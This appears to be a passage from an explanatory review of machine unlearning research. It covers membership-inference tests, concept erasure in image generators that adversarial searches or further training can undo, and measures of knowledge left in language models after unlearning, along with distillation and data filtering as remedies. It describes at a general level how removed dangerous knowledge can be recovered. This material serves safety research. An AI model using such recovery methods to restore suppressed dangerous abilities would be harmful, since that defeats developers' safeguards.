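Results for language models are mixed on how much a partial list matters. *PrivUn* (2026) tested the removal of personal information using between 5 and 100 per cent of the deletion set. When the unlearning method received only 5 per cent of the examples from the Enron email collection, one type of attack recovered less than 1 per cent of the information, both from those examples and from the rest. Deeper traces were harder to remove in both groups. By contrast, *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that incomplete requests left memorized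 data behind, and that requests including text the model had never memorized damaged its general usefulness without helping it forget.

A list can also be incomplete because each document on it is missing some words. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), hiding up to about 30 per cent of the text to be forgotten made little difference. This is an easier problem than the one in the 2024 paper, because the developer still has part of every document.

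## Do the findings hold for removing abilities from large models?

The 2022 paper's main warning, that an unlearning method can pass weak tests and still fail, has held up in larger models. The interclass confusion test is harder to apply to them, because an ability such as knowledge of dangerous biology is unlike a batch of mislabelled pictures. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 one includes tests on a language model, so applying their reasoning to one is an extrapolation.

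### How an ability differs from bad data

A company might want its language model to forget how to make viruses more dangerous, but no list of training documents corresponds exactly to that knowledge. Some of it comes from specialist papers, and some probably comes from ordinary microbiology textbooks, which the company wants to keep. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, such as a customer's photographs, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the developer may have only a few examples. If B contains every training example of the behaviour, the aim of unlearning is to match A(S − B) rather than A(S − F).

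Corrective unlearning has the same form as removing an ability, so the 2024 paper's argument about partial lists also applies here. A model retrained without a hundred virology papers can learn much of the same material from the thousands that remain. But Goel and colleagues knew exactly which images were bad, because they had planted them. For an ability, developers may be unable to specify B at all, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Even if they could, they could seldom afford to retrain a large model as a reference. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

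Success also looks different when a developer removes a dangerous ability. In the interclass confusion test, a repaired model starts giving right answers again, which it can hardly do without being able to tell cats from dogs. A model that has lost a dangerous ability should stop giving right answers, but a model can also do that by refusing, changing the subject or producing nonsense, even if it still has the ability. Wrong answers are therefore much weaker evidence that an ability is gone than right answers are that it is present.

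An ability is suppressed if the model no longer shows it in ordinary use. It is removed if, in addition, restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. A test based only on the model's answers can't reliably distinguish suppression from removal. Other parts of the 2022 approach apply better to removing abilities. Researchers can still plant something known in a small model, train a reference model without it, and test on questions that were not in the deletion set.

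### Stronger tests of deleted examples

Recent work on membership inference shows how much the assessment of an unlearning method can depend on the strength of the test, although membership inference concerns particular training examples rather than abilities. The usual attack applies one rule to every image. Hayes and colleagues made a separate rule for each image by comparing models that had unlearned it with models that had never trained on it. For each unlearning method, this took 256 original models, each unlearned 40 times with different deletion sets.

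The usual attack was less than 55 per cent accurate against the two best methods on CIFAR-10, where guessing is 50 per cent accurate. The tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. CF-k did little to protect most of the deleted images, although other values of k might have worked better. The group also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 300 extra examples, including invented private facts, and then tried to remove some of those examples. After further training on the retain set, the idea behind CF-k, the tailored attack was still at least 80 per cent accurate on everything except random strings.

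Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) strengthened the test again in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, using a framework called RULI. They targeted the images that models memorize most and mixed them with less memorable ones in the deletion set. When set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of images that were never in the training data, their attack identified 11.8 per cent of the targeted images that Scrub had supposedly removed. Their version of Hayes's test, which uses random images from one category, identified 1.1 per cent.

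RULI also separately measures how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one. One unlearning method prunes a network's smallest weights and then trains the rest further. After it was applied, an attacker could distinguish deleted images from unused ones only 54.4 per cent of the time, but an evaluator could distinguish the model's outputs from a retrained model's 81.1 per cent of the time. A method can therefore hide which images were in the training data and still produce a noticeably different model. As a side effect, four unlearning methods averaged only about 65 per cent accuracy on highly memorized images that should have stayed in the model, against 96 per cent for retraining.

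The framework also worked on two small language models, but Naderloui and colleagues warn that testing each example separately may be impractical for production-scale models.

### Erased concepts in image generators

Image generators offer a more direct test of removing an ability. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, guided by a written prompt. A developer may want it to stop producing pictures in a particular artist's style, for example. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. They distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that make it unlikely to produce the concept by any means.

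Four of the methods show the range. UCE edits the weights that connect the prompt to the picture. ESD-u trains the model to ignore the concept's name. Stereo looks for prompts that still produce the concept and trains against them. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after a search for inputs that restore it | Unrelated concepts |
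|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Stereo | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All four methods seem to work when tested with ordinary prompts. But the search shows that UCE mostly suppressed the concept, while gradient ascent came much closer to removing it. The two most thorough methods also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw everything else.

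Even Stereo was less thorough than the search suggests. Lu and colleagues gave it pictures for which the original model had completed the first 10 of 50 steps. The erased concept appeared in 21.2 per cent of the finished pictures, compared with 3.2 per cent for gradient ascent. This test provides weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because a partly finished picture already contains some information about the concept.

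Erased concepts can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained it further on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might when updating a product. With the erasure method ESD, a classifier recognized the erased celebrities in 14.4 per cent of the model's pictures before the further training and 95.0 per cent after it. With another method, MACE, the figure rose from 4.2 to 39.1 per cent.

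UCE barely changed, rising from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. It was the most stable method in this test but the easiest to undo in the other, so resistance to one kind of recovery is little evidence of resistance to another. UCE also often failed to erase violence, self-harm and similar content. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used it for this, 64.9 per cent of the pictures from prompts chosen to elicit such content were still unsafe before any further training.

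The group also analysed a simplified linear model to find out why erased concepts return. In this model, some return is unavoidable whenever new training pushes the weights in directions that overlap with those the erased concept used. This may explain why training on unrelated pictures is enough to bring a concept back, though real image generators are far from linear.

### What stays in a language model

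Much of the work on dangerous knowledge in language models uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and were chosen to be related to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Shashwat Goel, joint first author of the 2022 paper, also co-authored the benchmark.

A high score can show that a model knows relevant facts, but not that it could help someone make a weapon. Sometimes a model can score well without knowing the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the four-option biology questions, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

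Low scores have the opposite problem, because the knowledge may still be in the weights. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 398 publicly available models produced with eight unlearning methods. The models had learned facts about invented authors and then supposedly unlearned some of those facts. Because these people are invented, a reference model trained without the unlearned facts does not know them. Planting label errors gave the 2022 test the same advantage.

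Song and colleagues took questions on which a model no longer named the author and checked whether the name was still detectable in its middle layers. If a is the share of questions on which it was, the score is:

score = (a for the unlearned model − a for the reference) / (a for the original − a for the reference)

A score of 0 matches the reference model and 1 matches the original. The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models retained more than the reference, including many that had passed the standard tests. But the results varied a lot by method. For the NPO method, the median was 0.00, and fewer than half of the models exceeded the reference.

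The trace in the middle layers mattered because models with higher scores tended to recover more of the lost knowledge, and faster, when the group trained them further. The score could not predict which facts would come back. When the group trained models to lower the score, it fell, but more knowledge returned afterwards. Developers who use a measure like this to check their work should therefore be wary of training models to lower it.

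*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) points out that quantization, a routine way of saving memory by storing weights less precisely, can restore removed knowledge even without deliberate retraining.

The clearest evidence against judging removal by outputs comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models with two separable abilities, such as addition and subtraction, and multiplication and division. They also trained a reference model without any multiplication or division, then trained the original model to copy the reference's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they later trained both on multiplication and division, the original relearned them much faster than the reference learned them.

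The copy would nevertheless have passed almost any output comparison of the kind that unlearning researchers usually make.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

The same experiment suggests a remedy, which is to train a model with random starting weights to copy the reference. When Lee and colleagues did this, the model relearned multiplication and division about as slowly as the reference did. The two copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what was already in the original's weights.

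Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. A developer won't usually have a perfect reference to copy, so the group tried using an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The fresh copies were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The teacher still has to be good. In the arithmetic experiments, one unlearning method damaged addition and subtraction while leaving more of the ability to multiply and divide, and its copies were less resistant to retraining.

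Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model only partly and then repair it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

The number m sets how much of the old network to discard, and b sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the model starts from scratch. Increasing m makes the ability harder to recover but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, which may matter more to a developer who can't sort the whole dataset.

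These results come from artificial tasks and small models, with about 100 million weights in the language experiments. On WMDP, with a Google model of about two billion weights, the method again made knowledge harder to recover, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent, and other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the model's original training. That is plausible, but testing it would require a larger experiment. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could try unlearning first at little extra cost.

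### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also filter the data before training, so the model never learns the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from an automatically generated list. This removed about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a second model to keep harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

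The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that hid the alternative answers, and the group found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal signals that dangerous text produces. It did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it quickly stopped working after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models.

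A filter, like an audit, will probably miss some documents. Unlike the leftover poisoned images in the 2024 paper, the missed documents here apparently taught the models very little, possibly because knowledge of biology consists of many separate facts. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

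Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is few for a determined attacker, who may find good training material harder to obtain than computing time. Their models were much weaker than leading ones, and the tests covered only one subject. Filtering also cannot fix an existing model, so the developer would have to train a replacement.

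### When suppression is enough

Much of this evidence involves someone changing the weights. Anyone can do that to a model whose weights are public, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a company keeps the weights private and serves the model only through an interface, users can send prompts but can't retrain it, and the company can monitor and filter prompts and responses. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that, under standard conditions, suppression holds against users without access to the weights, though unusual prompts may still recover the knowledge.

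Suppression is good enough for some purposes. An image service that wants to stop offering pictures of a film character may not mind if a rare, carefully constructed prompt still produces one. Suppression can also do less damage to the model's other abilities. Some methods change the model's inputs, internal signals or outputs while it is running, without changing its weights. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods preserve general ability, although the knowledge may remain in the model.

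The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge, where a single success could matter. It also depends on the weights staying private and on the company's own updates not restoring what was suppressed. Ordinary further training brought erased celebrities back in the image generators without any attacker, so a company relying on suppression would need to test again after each update and before letting customers fine-tune the model.
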